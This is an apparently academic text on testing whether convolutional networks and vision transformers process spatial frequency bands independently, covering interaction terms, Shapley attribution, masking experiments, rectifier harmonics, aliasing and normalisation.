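Ablation can show that a group of units carries one frequency band to a network's output, but those units may respond differently when the image also contains another band. To call the bands independent is to claim that they don't, and the claim can take at least three forms:

| Form of independence | What the test should find |
|---|---|
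| Additive response | A unit's response to two gratings together equals the sum of its responses to each alone |
| Unchanged sensitivity | A mask in one band does not change the contrast needed to detect a target in another |
| Additive contribution | Removing two bands, or two groups of tuned units, changes the output by the sum of the separate changes |

In the human experiments with compound gratings and masks, researchers could measure only the observer's answers. In a network, they can apply the same tests to a single unit, a layer or the final answer.

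To test for an additive response, the experimenter shows the network a uniform grey image, a coarse grating, a fine grating, and the two gratings added together, and records the unit's response $r$ to each. The response is additive if

$$r(\text{both})-r(\text{coarse})-r(\text{fine})+r(\text{grey})=0$$

The grey image corrects for the unit's bias. A bias of 2 adds 2 to every response of a linear unit, so without the last term the calculation would give −2 and the unit would seem to combine the gratings nonlinearly.

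The test needs several relative phases and several contrasts, because faint gratings can hide an interaction. It should also measure the response at single positions, because averaging over the image can hide an interaction too. For example, if a feature map computes $(u+v)^2$ from a coarse signal $u$ and a fine signal $v$, the response at each position includes the cross-product $2uv$. For gratings of 14 and 56 cycles, this term averages to zero over the whole image, so the average response is exactly additive.

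### Passing one test and failing another

A broadly tuned linear unit simply adds its responses to signals at 14 and 56 cycles per image, but a mask in one band can still change its sensitivity to the other. Suppose the unit's output already varies with a standard deviation of 1, and random noise at 56 cycles adds independent variation with a standard deviation of 2. The total standard deviation is $\sqrt5$, or about 2.2, so a detector reading this unit needs about 2.2 times as much contrast to detect a 14-cycle grating as it would without the noise.

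Now suppose a network has one unit for each of two bands, with no connection between them, and its last stage names the object correctly if either unit gives enough evidence. A mask in one band does not affect the other unit, so sensitivity to the other band is unchanged. However, the bands' contributions to accuracy are not additive. Removing either band alone does not lower accuracy, because the other is enough, but removing both reduces the network to guessing.

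Interactions inside a network can also cancel before they reach the output. If one unit computes $u+v+uv$ and another computes $u+v-uv$, neither response is additive, but a later layer that adds them gets $2u+2v$, so the two bands contribute additively to the output.

### The interaction term and its scale

For contributions, the experimenter measures performance $v$ on images with both bands, with only the low band, with only the high band, and with neither. The interaction term is

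$$I=v(\text{both})-v(\text{low})-v(\text{high})+v(\text{neither})$$

The same formula works for ablations, where "low" is the network with the units tuned to high frequencies removed. The term is positive if the bands contribute more together than separately, and negative if each can partly replace the other.

Take an invented example in which a network's accuracy is 76 per cent with both bands, 40 with the low band, 30 with the high band and 10 with neither. The interaction term is $76-40-30+10$, or +16 percentage points, which looks like clear evidence that the network combines the bands. The log-odds of an accuracy $p$ are $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, and on that scale the same four results give

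$$1.15-(-0.41)-(-0.85)+(-2.20)\approx0.21$$

This interaction is small compared with the separate effects of the two bands, 1.79 and 1.35. With no interaction on the log-odds scale, accuracy with both bands would have been 72 per cent, only four points below the invented result.

Other scales are also reasonable. If the network had two independent chances to recognise the object, one per band, and failed only when both failed, the error rates for the two bands would multiply, so their logarithms would add.

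| Scale | Accuracy predicted for both bands without interaction |
|---|---|
| Logarithm of the error rate | 53% |
| Accuracy | 60% |
| Log-odds | 72% |

If the network had scored 66 per cent with both bands, the interaction would have been positive on the accuracy scale (+6 points) and negative on the log-odds scale (−0.28). A claim that two bands are independent, or that they help each other, is therefore incomplete without a stated scale.

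For a network, it is usually best to start with the category scores before softmax. If two paths meet only at a final linear layer, their contributions to these scores add exactly. Accuracy can still show an interaction, because an answer is correct only if the right category's score is the highest. In the invented cases below, the margin is the right category's score minus the score of its only serious rival, and each band adds 2 to the margin.

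| | Neither | Low | High | Both | $I$ for the margin | $I$ for correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard photograph | −3 | −1 | −1 | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| Easy photograph | −1 | +1 | +1 | +3 | 0 | −1 |

The network combines the bands in the same way in both photographs, but the bands seem synergistic in the hard one and redundant in the easy one. A dataset with more hard photographs could therefore change the sign of the interaction in accuracy even if the network stayed the same. Converting the average accuracy to log-odds does not solve this, because the result still depends on how the margins are distributed.

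Some interactions remain under any change of scale that preserves the order of the results. For example, adding the high band might raise accuracy from 10 to 30 per cent when the low band is absent but lower it from 40 to 35 per cent when the low band is present. No such rescaling can make a rise and a fall equal, so this pattern is much stronger evidence of interaction than a difference between two rises.

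The interaction term also has a larger sampling error than any of the four accuracies. With 1,000 different images in each condition, the invented +16 points would have a standard error of 2.7 points. With about 31 images per condition, as in the 2023 masking experiment, the standard error would be 15 points. Using the same images in all four conditions usually reduces the error, because the experimenter can calculate the term for each image and then average.

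### Dividing credit with Shapley values

When bands interact, removing them one at a time no longer gives each an unambiguous share of the performance. In the invented example, adding the low band raises accuracy by 30 points if the high band is absent and by 46 if it is present. The Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players, averages over every order in which the players could arrive:

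| Order | Credit to low band | Credit to high band |
|---|---|---|
| Low, then high | 30 | 36 |
| High, then low | 46 | 20 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 38 | 28 |

Each band's value is its separate effect plus half of the interaction term, which gives 30 + 8 = 38 points for one band and 20 + 8 = 28 points for the other. The two values add up to 66 points, the whole gain from 10 to 76 per cent.

The Shapley values alone do not show whether there was an interaction, because the rule divides any interaction between the bands. A second network with accuracies of 76, 48, 38 and 10 per cent has an interaction term of zero but the same Shapley values, 38 and 28.

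Chen, Ren and Yan (2022), in *Rethinking and Improving Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks*, applied the method to individual Fourier components of an image. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Treat every component except zero frequency as a player. The zero-frequency component sets the image's mean brightness and always stays.
2. Put the components in a random order. Start from an image with none of them and add them back one at a time, converting to pixels after each addition.
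3. Record how much each addition changes the network's output for the correct category.
4. Repeat with new random orders and average the changes for each component.

Sampling is necessary because even a 32×32-pixel image, with 1,023 components, has far too many possible orders to enumerate. The printed definition also treats the two mirror-image components of each grating, at $(u,v)$ and $(-u,-v)$, as separate players. Removing only one leaves complex pixel values, and keeping their real part would halve the grating's amplitude rather than remove the grating.

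On CIFAR10, a normally trained ResNet-18 had clearly positive Shapley values at low frequencies and values near zero at high frequencies. When the images were adversarially perturbed, the high-frequency values became clearly negative. In an adversarially trained ResNet-18, the values were large and positive at low frequencies and near zero at high frequencies, with or without perturbations. Chen, Ren and Yan conclude that adversarial training improves robustness by giving up the information in high frequencies.

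An average near zero does not show that the ordinary network ignored high frequencies in clean photographs, because positive and negative values from different photographs can cancel. In a picture of a goldfish, the components with positive values were mostly low-frequency, while in a picture of a shark they mainly formed the outline. The paper also describes the contribution of high frequencies as nearly zero in one passage and as remarkably positive in the next.

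High-frequency components also far outnumber low-frequency ones, so their combined contribution can be large even if each has a small value. A 32×32-pixel image has 80 components at or below 5 cycles per image, excluding zero frequency, and 943 above. If each low-frequency component had a value of 0.06 and each high-frequency one 0.005, the two groups would contribute almost equally, with totals of 4.8 and 4.7. This may partly explain why the ordinary CIFAR10 network tested by Krishnamachari and colleagues had tiny values at high frequencies but still failed on low-pass images.

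To compare categories, Chen, Ren and Yan averaged the absolute values for components above 70 per cent of the maximum frequency. Categories with larger averages in the ordinary network had lower adversarial accuracy in the adversarially trained one, with a correlation of −0.88 across only ten categories. The vehicles were relatively robust and most of the animals were not, so any property that separates vehicles from animals could produce a similar correlation.

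They also split adversarial perturbations by the Shapley values of the components they changed. Perturbing only the components with positive values caused nearly as many errors as the full perturbation, while perturbing only those with negative values caused far fewer. This experiment has the four conditions needed for an interaction term, but the error rate is a poor scale for measuring it because the full perturbation caused errors on nearly every image. The rate could hardly have been higher, even if the effects of the two halves added up or reinforced each other.

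Chen, Ren and Yan acknowledge that Shapley values suit additive models best. For the function $x_1x_2x_3$, each variable receives a third of the credit whatever its value, although the output is zero if any of them is zero. They argue that a convolutional network is approximately linear in the frequency components. A single convolution is exactly linear. But in a linear network, removing one component at a time would give the same credit as averaging over thousands of orderings of the components, so their argument weakens the case for using Shapley values.

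Grouping components into bands greatly reduces the computation. *Human-interpretable model explainability on high-dimensional data* (2020) grouped the components of a 224-pixel image into 25 frequency bins and compared two pretrained ResNet-50s. The adversarially trained network depended mainly on low frequencies, while the ordinary one was sensitive to higher ones, which agrees with the later CIFAR10 results. *Interpreting Global Perturbation Robustness of Image Models using Axiomatic Spectral Importance Decomposition* (2024) also divides importance among frequencies to study robustness.

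However, the choice of bins can change how Shapley values divide the credit. In the function $x_1x_2x_3$, the first two variables together receive two thirds of the credit when they are separate players, but only half when they are grouped as one player. The boundaries between frequency bands are conventions, so a Shapley value for "low frequencies" depends partly on where the experimenter sets them.

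When there are only a few bands, it is better to measure their interactions than to divide them among the bands. Seven octave-wide bands can be present or absent in 128 combinations, so testing every combination on 1,000 photographs takes 128,000 passes through the network, with no need to sample the orders in which bands are added. The experimenter can then calculate the interaction between each of the 21 pairs of bands under all 32 combinations of the other five. Reporting the spread of these 32 values as well as their average would show whether two bands interact only when a third is present.

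### Masking gratings inside a network

A masking experiment tests independence between bands only if the mask and the target are in different bands, but the best-known results for networks come from masks that contain the target's own frequency.

Cai, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Do computer vision foundation models learn the low-level characteristics of the human visual system?*, tested 45 image encoders, the parts of large pretrained models that turn an image into features. The models included DINOv2, OpenCLIP and SAM, which is trained to outline objects. The researchers did not train a classifier on the features, as Akbarinia and colleagues had done, because its training could bias the result. They instead gave the encoder two images and measured the angle between the feature vectors:

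$$S=\frac1\pi\arccos\frac{F_T\cdot F_R}{\lVert F_T\rVert\,\lVert F_R\rVert}$$

For contrast detection, one image was uniform and the other contained a faint pattern. For masking, both contained the mask and only one contained the target. Cai and colleagues varied the target's contrast from half to twice the human threshold, which is the contrast at which people can just detect the target, and repeated this for different mask contrasts. The alignment score is the rank correlation between the multiple of the human threshold and the angle. It is 1 if the angle depends only on that multiple.

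Neither masking test can show whether one frequency band affects another, because both masks contained the target's frequency. In one test, the mask was a grating of 2 cycles per degree (about 7.5 cycles per image on the 224-pixel images), and the target was a small patch of grating with the same frequency and phase. In the other, the mask was noise containing all frequencies up to 12 cycles per degree (about 45 cycles per image), and the target was a patch at 1.2 cycles per degree (about 4.5 cycles per image).

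| Encoder | Grating mask | Noise mask |
|---|---|---|
| None (raw pixels) | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| DINOv2 ViT-B/14 with registers (extra tokens) | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/32, trained on LAION-2B | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/32, trained on OpenAI's data | 0.40 | 0.77 |
| SAM ViT-B | 0.41 | 0.44 |

Some encoders match human masking closely. The two OpenCLIP networks have the same architecture but match it to different degrees, so the match depends on training. A stronger target usually produces a larger angle whatever the mask does, so a moderately positive score is weak evidence, which is why the comparison with raw pixels matters.

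Agreement was much worse for contrast detection. On light-and-dark grating patches of different frequencies, the highest-scoring encoder reached 0.59, compared with 0.47 for raw pixels. None of the encoders shown in detail followed the human sensitivity curve. DINOv2 had a roughly band-pass response, while OpenCLIP's sensitivity varied irregularly with frequency.

The contrast-matching test measured the contrast at which a grating of another frequency produces the same response as a grating of 5 cycles per degree. For high-contrast gratings, DINOv2 and OpenCLIP needed roughly equal contrast at most frequencies, as people do. But the best encoder's error was 0.260, only slightly lower than the 0.266 for raw pixels, which respond to contrast regardless of frequency. The test also presents one grating at a time, so it provides no evidence about how two bands combine.

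Repeating the masking tests with the mask in a different band would not be enough, because the angle can create masking between bands that the encoder keeps completely separate. Suppose an encoder has three features, one each for mean brightness, the coarse band and the fine band. A faint fine target of strength $t$ changes the features from $(1,0,0)$ to $(1,0,t)$, an angle of about $t$. With a coarse mask of strength $M$, they change from $(1,M,0)$ to $(1,M,t)$, and the angle is about

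$$\frac{t}{\sqrt{1+M^2}}$$

A mask of strength 1 therefore reduces the angle by 29 per cent, although the fine feature's response is unchanged. The Euclidean distance between the feature vectors is $t$ with or without the mask. Cai and colleagues tried several measures and chose the angle because it agreed best with the human data. That is reasonable for comparing encoders with people, but it would bias a test of independence.

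Saini, Adsumilli and Bovik (2026), in *JLD*, found masking with a Euclidean measure. They built a distance between images from the patch tokens of a small DINOv2 transformer after the first of its 12 blocks. They projected each token onto the 64 of 384 directions to which the network's final output is most sensitive, using the same projection for every image.

They then added faint gratings of 1/8 cycle per pixel, or 28 cycles across 224 pixels, to 16 photographs and measured how much the projected tokens changed at each location. Sensitivity fell as local contrast rose, with a median rank correlation of −0.89 across the photographs. In one photograph analyzed in more detail, the correlation over 234 small regions was −0.86, and sensitivity was 2.3 times as high in the smoothest quarter of the image as in the most textured quarter.

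This is strong evidence that the response to a grating depends on what else is in the image. That dependence cannot come from the patch embedding alone, which is linear and responds equally to a given grating on any background. But the mask was the photograph's own texture, which generally contains a wide range of frequencies, including those near the target. The correlation could come entirely from texture at about 28 cycles per image, entirely from other bands, or from both.

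Results for orientation suggest that similar components mask each other most. Of the 86 regions in which brightness changed mainly in one direction, 91 per cent were most sensitive to gratings that varied in a direction more than 60 degrees away. For example, a grating that cut across the slats of a fence changed the tokens more than one aligned with them. This shows that masking depends on orientation, but testing whether it also depends on frequency would require repeating the experiment with separate frequency bands.

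A masking experiment could use a target of 14 cycles per image and octave-wide noise masks of equal contrast centred on 3.5, 14 and 56 cycles. The 14-cycle mask checks that the method can detect masking. If only that mask raises the target's detection threshold, sensitivity at 14 cycles is independent of bands two octaves away, at the contrasts tested. Another mask could be noise near 56 cycles whose contrast rises and falls 14 times across the image. This mask has no power at the target's frequency, but in people, such modulated masks can affect detection of a much coarser grating when unmodulated ones do not.

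The choice of detector also affects the conclusion. If a linear detector is trained without masks and then frozen, a mask can raise the threshold just by adding variation to the units the detector uses. A detector trained with masks present can give those units little or no weight if other units carry the target signal without interference from the mask. If the threshold rises for the frozen detector but not for the retrained one, the layer still contains a target signal that is separable from the mask.

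### Networks with separate frequency paths

Some architectures split their features into paths intended for low and high frequencies. Cutting the connections between these paths and measuring what the network loses seems to be a direct test of independence. Octave Convolution (2019) stores some of a layer's feature maps at half resolution and the rest at full resolution, and applies convolutions both within and between the two groups. HiLo attention (2022) splits a transformer's attention heads into one group that works within small windows and another that attends to averages over windows.

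Si, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Inception Transformer*, split the feature maps in each block between attention, for low frequencies, and a combination of max pooling and convolution, for high frequencies. The share given to the high-frequency path falls with depth, from two thirds in the first stage of the small model to a twelfth in the last. The block then joins the results into $Y_c$ and fuses them:

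$$Y=\mathrm{FC}\big(Y_c+\mathrm{DwConv}(Y_c)\big)$$

DwConv is a depthwise convolution, which filters each feature map separately, and FC is a linear layer that mixes all the feature maps at each position.

The names of these paths describe their operations better than the frequencies they carry. A full-resolution feature map can represent coarse structure as well as fine detail, and the Inception Transformer divides its feature maps between the two paths without filtering them first. Si and colleagues found that the attention path's output was more concentrated at low frequencies and that the other operations strengthened high ones. However, this is a difference of degree, and the frequencies are those of the feature grid rather than the image.

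Removing the depthwise convolution would not separate the paths, because that convolution never mixes feature maps. The linear layer and the MLP layer after it mix them, and the next block then divides the mixed features again. Separating the paths would require splitting all these layers, along with the normalisation that pools over features and the convolutions between stages.

Si and colleagues removed whole paths instead of the exchange between them, so their results do not measure what the exchange is worth. They trained each version for 100 epochs (passes through the training images) on ImageNet:

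| Operations in the block | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Attention only | 80.8% |
| Attention and max pooling | 81.0% |
| Attention, max pooling and convolution | 81.2% |

The full version was also slightly smaller and faster, so the extra operations are useful. But each version was trained without the operations it lacks, so the 0.4-point difference shows that the high-frequency path is replaceable. It doesn't measure how much the finished network depends on that path.

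The same caution applies to the exchange between paths. A network trained without the exchange might score only one point lower than the original, even if removing the exchange from the original after training would lower its score by 30 points.

Cutting the exchange can greatly reduce performance even if the bands do not interact. For example, if one path only adds a copy of its output to the other, cutting that connection may ruin the network's answers even though the contributions were additive. The experimenter should therefore measure the interaction term before and after cutting the exchange, using category scores as well as accuracy. An interaction that disappears after the cut probably depended on the exchange.

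A network built so that the frequency bands cannot interact would help to check the method. One subnetwork receives only the frequencies below a cutoff, another receives only those above it, and the output is the sum of their category scores. The interaction term for the margin between any two categories must then be zero for every photograph. Any interaction in this network's accuracy therefore comes from using accuracy as the scale, and its size indicates how much of the interaction in an ordinary network's accuracy might also come from the scale.

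## Why frequency bands interact inside a network

A network can keep frequency bands separate without giving each band its own path. A stack of convolutions does this if it has no rectifiers, normalisation or subsampling and uses circular padding, which fills the space beyond each edge of the image with pixels from the opposite edge. Each convolution then changes a grating's amplitude and phase but not its frequency. A layer with several feature maps mixes amplitudes across maps only within the same frequency.

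If a network is linear, its responses to two gratings add. If it also treats every position alike, each grating keeps its frequency. A network can have one of these properties without the other. Most networks pad the image with zeros, which cuts gratings off at the border and creates some power at other frequencies there, but the responses still add. Subsampling also preserves addition but moves gratings to new frequencies. Rectifiers and most kinds of normalisation are nonlinear, so the response to two gratings together is no longer the sum of the responses to each.

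### Rectifiers create new frequencies

ReLU, the usual rectifier in convolutional networks, sets negative values to zero. Applied to $\cos x$, it leaves the half of each cycle between $-\pi/2$ and $\pi/2$ and removes the rest. The result is symmetric and repeats every $2\pi$, so it is a sum of cosines. Its constant term is the average over a cycle, $\frac{1}{2\pi}\int_{-\pi/2}^{\pi/2}\cos x\,dx=\frac1\pi$. The amplitude of $\cos nx$ is

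$$a_n=\frac1\pi\int_{-\pi/2}^{\pi/2}\cos x\cos nx\,dx=\frac1\pi\left[\frac{\sin\frac{(n+1)\pi}{2}}{n+1}+\frac{\sin\frac{(n-1)\pi}{2}}{n-1}\right]\quad(n\ge2)$$

For $n=1$ the integral is $\pi/2$, so $a_1=\frac12$. For every other odd $n$ both sines are zero. For $n=2$ the bracket is $-\frac13+1=\frac23$. The series is therefore

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(\cos x)=\frac1\pi+\frac12\cos x+\frac{2}{3\pi}\cos2x-\frac{2}{15\pi}\cos4x+\frac{2}{35\pi}\cos6x-\dots$$

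Excluding the mean, about 15 per cent of the image's power is now at twice the original frequency. *Full-Precision and Ternarised Neural Networks with Tunnel-Diode Activation Functions* (2025) reports a numerical check that agrees with the series, in which ReLU added peaks at the second, fourth and sixth harmonics to the spectrum of a sine wave.

With two gratings, the rectifier also creates frequencies that neither would produce alone. The simplest nonlinearity that does this is squaring:

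$$(a\cos\alpha+b\cos\beta)^2=\frac{a^2}{2}(1+\cos2\alpha)+\frac{b^2}{2}(1+\cos2\beta)+ab\cos(\alpha+\beta)+ab\cos(\alpha-\beta)$$

The first two terms are the squares of the separate gratings. The last two, at the sum and difference of the frequencies, are the interaction term, which engineers call intermodulation. In *DC is all you need*, Kechris, Dan and colleagues (2024) connected this to ReLU by writing ReLU as $(x+\sqrt{x^2})/2$ and expanding the square root in powers. Every power contains more sums and differences of the input frequencies. Their 100-term expansion had a relative error of 0.69 on a test signal of four cosines, which is large unless the number is a percentage. The expansion's accuracy does not affect which new frequencies are possible, because any function applied point by point to a sum of gratings can produce only whole-number combinations of their frequencies.

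Suppose a first-layer filter passes gratings of 56 and 70 cycles per image, which are a third of an octave apart. After the rectifier, its feature map also contains a component at 14 cycles, the difference between the two. A filter in the next layer tuned to 14 cycles responds to this component as it would to a real grating. If the image also contains a real 14-cycle grating, the two signals add or cancel depending on their phases. Similarly, in the human experiment, a compound of high frequencies masked a grating at 2.2 cycles per degree, the difference between neighbouring components. In people, the distortion may come before the first filters, but in a convolutional network the first rectifier always follows the first convolution.

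Frequency bands also interact in the constant term. Many networks end with global average pooling, which replaces each feature map with its mean. If a filter passes a grating of amplitude 1 with gain $b$, the mean after ReLU is $b/\pi$, which varies with the grating's frequency because $b$ does. Kechris and colleagues used this to tell apart sine waves at about 3, 5 and 10 Hz with one untrained kernel of two random weights. But the means for two gratings do not add. With a gain of 1, one grating gives $1/\pi$, or 0.32, while two together give $4/\pi^2$, or 0.41, averaged over their relative phases, instead of 0.64.

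How far frequencies spread over many layers depends on the kernels between the rectifiers. A second ReLU directly after the first does nothing, because no negative values remain. Kechris and colleagues compared two simple networks that applied the same kernel at every layer. With a kernel that takes differences between neighbouring values, the rectifiers gradually filled the whole spectrum. With a moving average, each convolution removed most of the new high frequencies. They also recorded signals inside a trained network that estimates heart rate from an optical sensor. Its first three convolutional layers produced frequencies at multiples of the heart rate, and average pooling then removed the higher ones. These signals were one-dimensional, so the recordings do not show how far frequencies spread in a network that processes photographs.

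Residual connections should limit the spread by adding back the original signal. In $\cos x+\mathrm{ReLU}(\cos x)$, the second harmonic is 14 per cent as strong as the fundamental, compared with 42 per cent after ReLU alone. *Ringing ReLUs* (Mehmeti-Göpel, Hartmann and Wand) found that each nonlinear layer adds harmonics, that the effect grows with depth and that residual connections reduce it. These results come from the Fourier transform of the network's output as its weights changed along a random line, not from the spectra of images. The mathematics of the rectifier is the same, but the sizes of the effects may not carry over. *On the Loss Landscape of Deep Neural Networks* (Mehmeti-Göpel, 2024) also reports that the extra high frequencies largely disappeared after a few steps of training.

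### Subsampling gives fine gratings a false frequency

A layer with stride 2 keeps every second sample. For a grating of 0.4 cycles per pixel, sample number $m$ of the new grid is

$$\cos(2\pi\cdot0.4\cdot2m)=\cos(2\pi\cdot0.8m)=\cos(2\pi\cdot0.2m)$$

The last step holds because $m$ is a whole number, so $0.8m$ and $-0.2m$ differ by $m$ complete cycles. A frequency of 0.2 cycles per sample on the new grid is 0.1 cycles per original pixel, so the grating's frequency has dropped by two octaves. A real grating of 0.1 cycles per pixel gives the same samples. If the image contains both gratings with opposite phase, they cancel and the feature map is uniform. Shifting the image one pixel to the right moves the false grating four pixels to the left.

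Subsampling is a linear operation, so testing only for additive responses will not reveal the interaction it causes between frequency bands. A masking test would reveal it, because subsampling turns random noise near 0.4 cycles per pixel into noise near 0.1, and a later unit tuned to 0.1 then needs more contrast to detect its target.

*Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (Zhang, 2019) shows that max pooling has the same problem. Max pooling is equivalent to taking the maximum at every position and then dropping samples. With windows of two pixels, the signal [0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1] becomes [0, 1, 0, 1], but after a shift of one pixel it becomes [1, 1, 1, 1]. Zhang reduces the problem by blurring between the two steps. With a [1, 2, 1]/4 blur, the two outputs are [0.5, 1, 0.5, 1] and [0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75], which are more alike.

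Zhang tested the remedy by measuring how often a network assigns the same class to two shifted copies of a photograph. In ResNet-50, blur kernels of two, three and five pixels raised this consistency by 0.8, 1.7 and 2.1 percentage points. Doubling the number of layers raised it by only 0.6 points. Accuracy on ImageNet also rose, by 0.7 to 0.9 points, so accurate classification did not require the aliased components that the blur removed.

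Consistency is an indirect measure of aliasing. *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks* (2020) achieves perfect consistency under circular shifts without blurring, by selecting samples that shift with the image, but those samples can still be aliased.

Ribeiro and Schön (2021), in *How convolutional neural networks deal with aliasing*, measured aliasing directly by running ImageNet photographs through a trained ResNet-34 and comparing the spectrum of every feature map just before and after each subsampling step. Each frequency on the new grid receives components from four frequencies on the old one. They counted a component as significant if its amplitude was more than a tenth of the largest on the new grid, and a frequency as aliased if any significant component came from a different frequency on the old grid. Roughly half of all frequencies were aliased, with more in the later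 layers. In most of these, several significant components had merged. The count treats weak and strong frequencies alike if they pass the threshold, so it does not measure how much of the signal's power was aliased.

The aliasing had little visible effect on the network's answers, as its extent was almost the same for photographs the network classified correctly and those it got wrong. Ribeiro and Schön also trained a 20-layer ResNet to distinguish 400 two-dimensional wave patterns by frequency. The ResNet reached 99.2 per cent accuracy, although more than half of the frequencies in its intermediate layers were aliased.

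They attribute this success to redundancy between feature maps. For example, one kernel might copy each pixel and another the pixel to its right. With stride 2, each feature map holds half of the pixels and aliases every fine grating, but the two maps together hold the whole row. A layer can therefore keep the bands distinguishable even when its individual units do not, so testing units and testing layers may lead to different conclusions about independence.

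Blurring reduces aliasing but cannot remove all of it. The [1, 2, 1]/4 kernel still passes 10 per cent of a grating at 0.4 cycles per pixel and 35 per cent at 0.3. It also removes 35 per cent of a grating at 0.2, which the new grid could have represented correctly. Grabinski, Jung and colleagues (2022), in *FrequencyLowCut Pooling*, therefore take the Fourier transform of each feature map, discard everything above the new Nyquist limit and transform the rest back. This removes all aliasing from the subsampling step itself. However, Grabinski, Keuper and Keuper (2023), in *Fix your downsampling ASAP!*, found that the sharp cutoff leaves other artefacts, which they reduced with a modified version of the method.

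Aliasing might make networks easier to attack if fine perturbations reappear as coarse structure, but the evidence is mixed. On CIFAR10, FrequencyLowCut pooling alone raised accuracy under a weak attack from 7.2 to 10.0 per cent, which Grabinski and colleagues call marginal. *Aliasing is a Driver of Adversarial Attacks* (2022) reports that reducing aliasing makes classifiers more robust without adversarial training. Ribeiro and Schön found only a small increase in aliasing when they attacked their network. FrequencyLowCut pooling helped most clearly when combined with a fast form of adversarial training that often produces networks that resist only the attack used in training. Under a stronger set of attacks, the network with FrequencyLowCut pooling scored 36.7 per cent, compared with 0.1 per cent for one with blurring.

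Even perfect filtering before subsampling does not stop aliasing that starts in the rectifier. For example, rectifying a grating of 0.3 cycles per pixel produces a fourth harmonic at 1.2, which is far above the Nyquist limit and reappears at 0.2 with about 4 per cent of the original amplitude. A filter that removes everything above 0.25 then removes the original grating but leaves the false one at 0.2. *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (2018) proposes that this nonlinear aliasing is why blurring helped ImageNet networks so little in its tests. For images unlike those in training, a one-pixel shift still changed the blurred networks' answers up to 20 per cent of the time.

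Later designs also address aliasing caused by the nonlinearity. According to *Alias-Free Latent Diffusion Models* (2025), work on the image generator StyleGAN3 first identified rectifiers as a source of aliasing, and Alias-Free Convnets then replaced them with polynomials. A polynomial of degree 2 can at most double the highest frequency in a feature map, so a map enlarged by a suitable factor can represent every frequency the polynomial produces. *Alias-Free ViT* (2025) enlarges the feature maps before the nonlinearity and shrinks them afterwards, and also changes the patch embedding, normalisation and attention of a vision transformer.

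These designs prevent new frequencies from aliasing, but they do not make the bands independent. Squaring the sum of two gratings at 56 and 70 cycles produces a component at 14 cycles, even on a grid fine enough to avoid aliasing.

### Normalisation makes one band's gain depend on another

With $E_i$ for the response of filter $i$, a common form of divisive normalisation is

$$R_i=\frac{E_i^2}{\sigma^2+\sum_j w_{ij}E_j^2}$$

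The constant $\sigma$ sets the level of activity at which the division starts to matter, and $w_{ij}$ is the influence of filter $j$ on filter $i$. Let $\sigma$ and all weights be 1, and let a coarse grating drive one filter with strength 1. Alone, the grating produces a response of 1/2. If a fine grating also drives a second filter with strength 2, the coarse filter's response falls to 1/6, although its input is unchanged. This happens however far apart the two bands are, as long as $w_{ij}$ is positive.

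Transformers use layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean $\mu$ of a token's values and divides by their standard deviation $s$:

$$y_i=\gamma_i\frac{x_i-\mu}{\sqrt{s^2+\epsilon}}+\beta_i$$

Here $\gamma_i$ and $\beta_i$ are learned and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose a coarse grating adds variance $s_c^2$ to the token's values, a fine grating adds $s_f^2$ in an unrelated pattern, and position information, biases and mean brightness account for $s_0^2$. The gain on the coarse pattern is then proportional to

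$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{s_0^2+s_c^2+s_f^2+\epsilon}}$$

If $s_0$ and $s_c$ are both 1, a fine grating with $s_f=2$ reduces this gain from 0.71 to 0.41. This could contribute to Saini and colleagues' finding that a DINOv2 transformer became less sensitive to faint gratings where the photograph had more contrast. Apart from $\gamma_i$, layer normalisation divides every value in the token by the same number, so it preserves the ratio of coarse to fine signal. The lower gain therefore reduces the sensitivity of a detector with a fixed threshold, but not that of a later stage that uses only this ratio.

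Softmax attention also makes frequency bands interact. Its weights depend on the image, so fine detail can change how it combines coarse values. Suppose two tokens carry coarse values of 3 and 1 and have equal scores, so attention returns their average, 2. If fine stripes in the first patch raise its score by 2, its weight rises from 0.5 to $e^2/(1+e^2)$, or 0.88, and the coarse output becomes 2.76, even though the coarse values are the same.

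Batch normalisation, which is standard in ResNets, uses nearly the same formula as layer normalisation but does not make frequency bands interact once training is over. During training, it computes a mean and a variance for each feature map over all the images in a batch. At inference it uses stored values instead, so it multiplies each feature map by a fixed number and adds another. This operation keeps responses additive, apart from a constant that the grey-image correction removes. A trained ResNet therefore lacks this source of interaction, which most vision transformers have in every block.

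These standard layers normalise as a by-product of a method for stable training, but some networks include normalisation as a model of vision. *PerceptNet* (2019) describes a convolutional network that estimates how different two images look to people. The network's stages, including its nonlinearity, are based on the human visual system. The nonlinearity is a form of divisive normalisation with learned weights, so training can set how strongly each filter suppresses the others. The network performed about as well as comparable deep networks with far fewer parameters. *Parametric PerceptNet* (2024) continues this work with another biologically inspired network for judging image quality.

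If the filters in such a network are tuned to frequency, $w_{ij}$ directly describes how strongly one band suppresses another at that stage. Even if the network predicts human ratings well, it may not need this suppression, because normalisation within each band might be enough. Retraining the network with all weights between bands fixed at zero would test whether it is.

### Units that compare frequencies across a boundary

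Training can also produce units that compare frequency bands. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* describes 15 such units in mixed3a, a layer about a third of the way through InceptionV1. They respond to fine texture on one side of a boundary and coarse or smooth structure on the other.

*High-Low Frequency Detectors* uses three kinds of evidence to identify units that respond to boundaries between high and low spatial frequencies. Images optimised from noise to excite each unit developed fine texture on only one side, even when the optimisation encouraged variety. The training photographs that most excited one unit often showed a sharp object against a blurred background, such as the lattice of a microphone, but some showed other contrasts, such as the brushed metal of a music player beside its smooth screen. In artificial images with a fine pattern on one side and a coarse one on the other,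 each unit responded to a limited range of boundary orientations, and together the units covered all 360 degrees.

These units receive their strongest connections from two groups in the previous layer, one responsive to fine textures and the other to coarse ones. To check the grouping, the study used non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates a large table of weights with a few patterns. The factorisation recovered a high-frequency factor and a low-frequency factor, each a weighted group of units. In tests with artificial textures, both factors responded to frequency as expected, and their responses varied little with orientation. The detector for one orientation is excited when the high-frequency factor is active on the left and the low-frequency factor on the right, and inhibited when the arrangement is reversed. Other detectors use the same two factors with the layout rotated.

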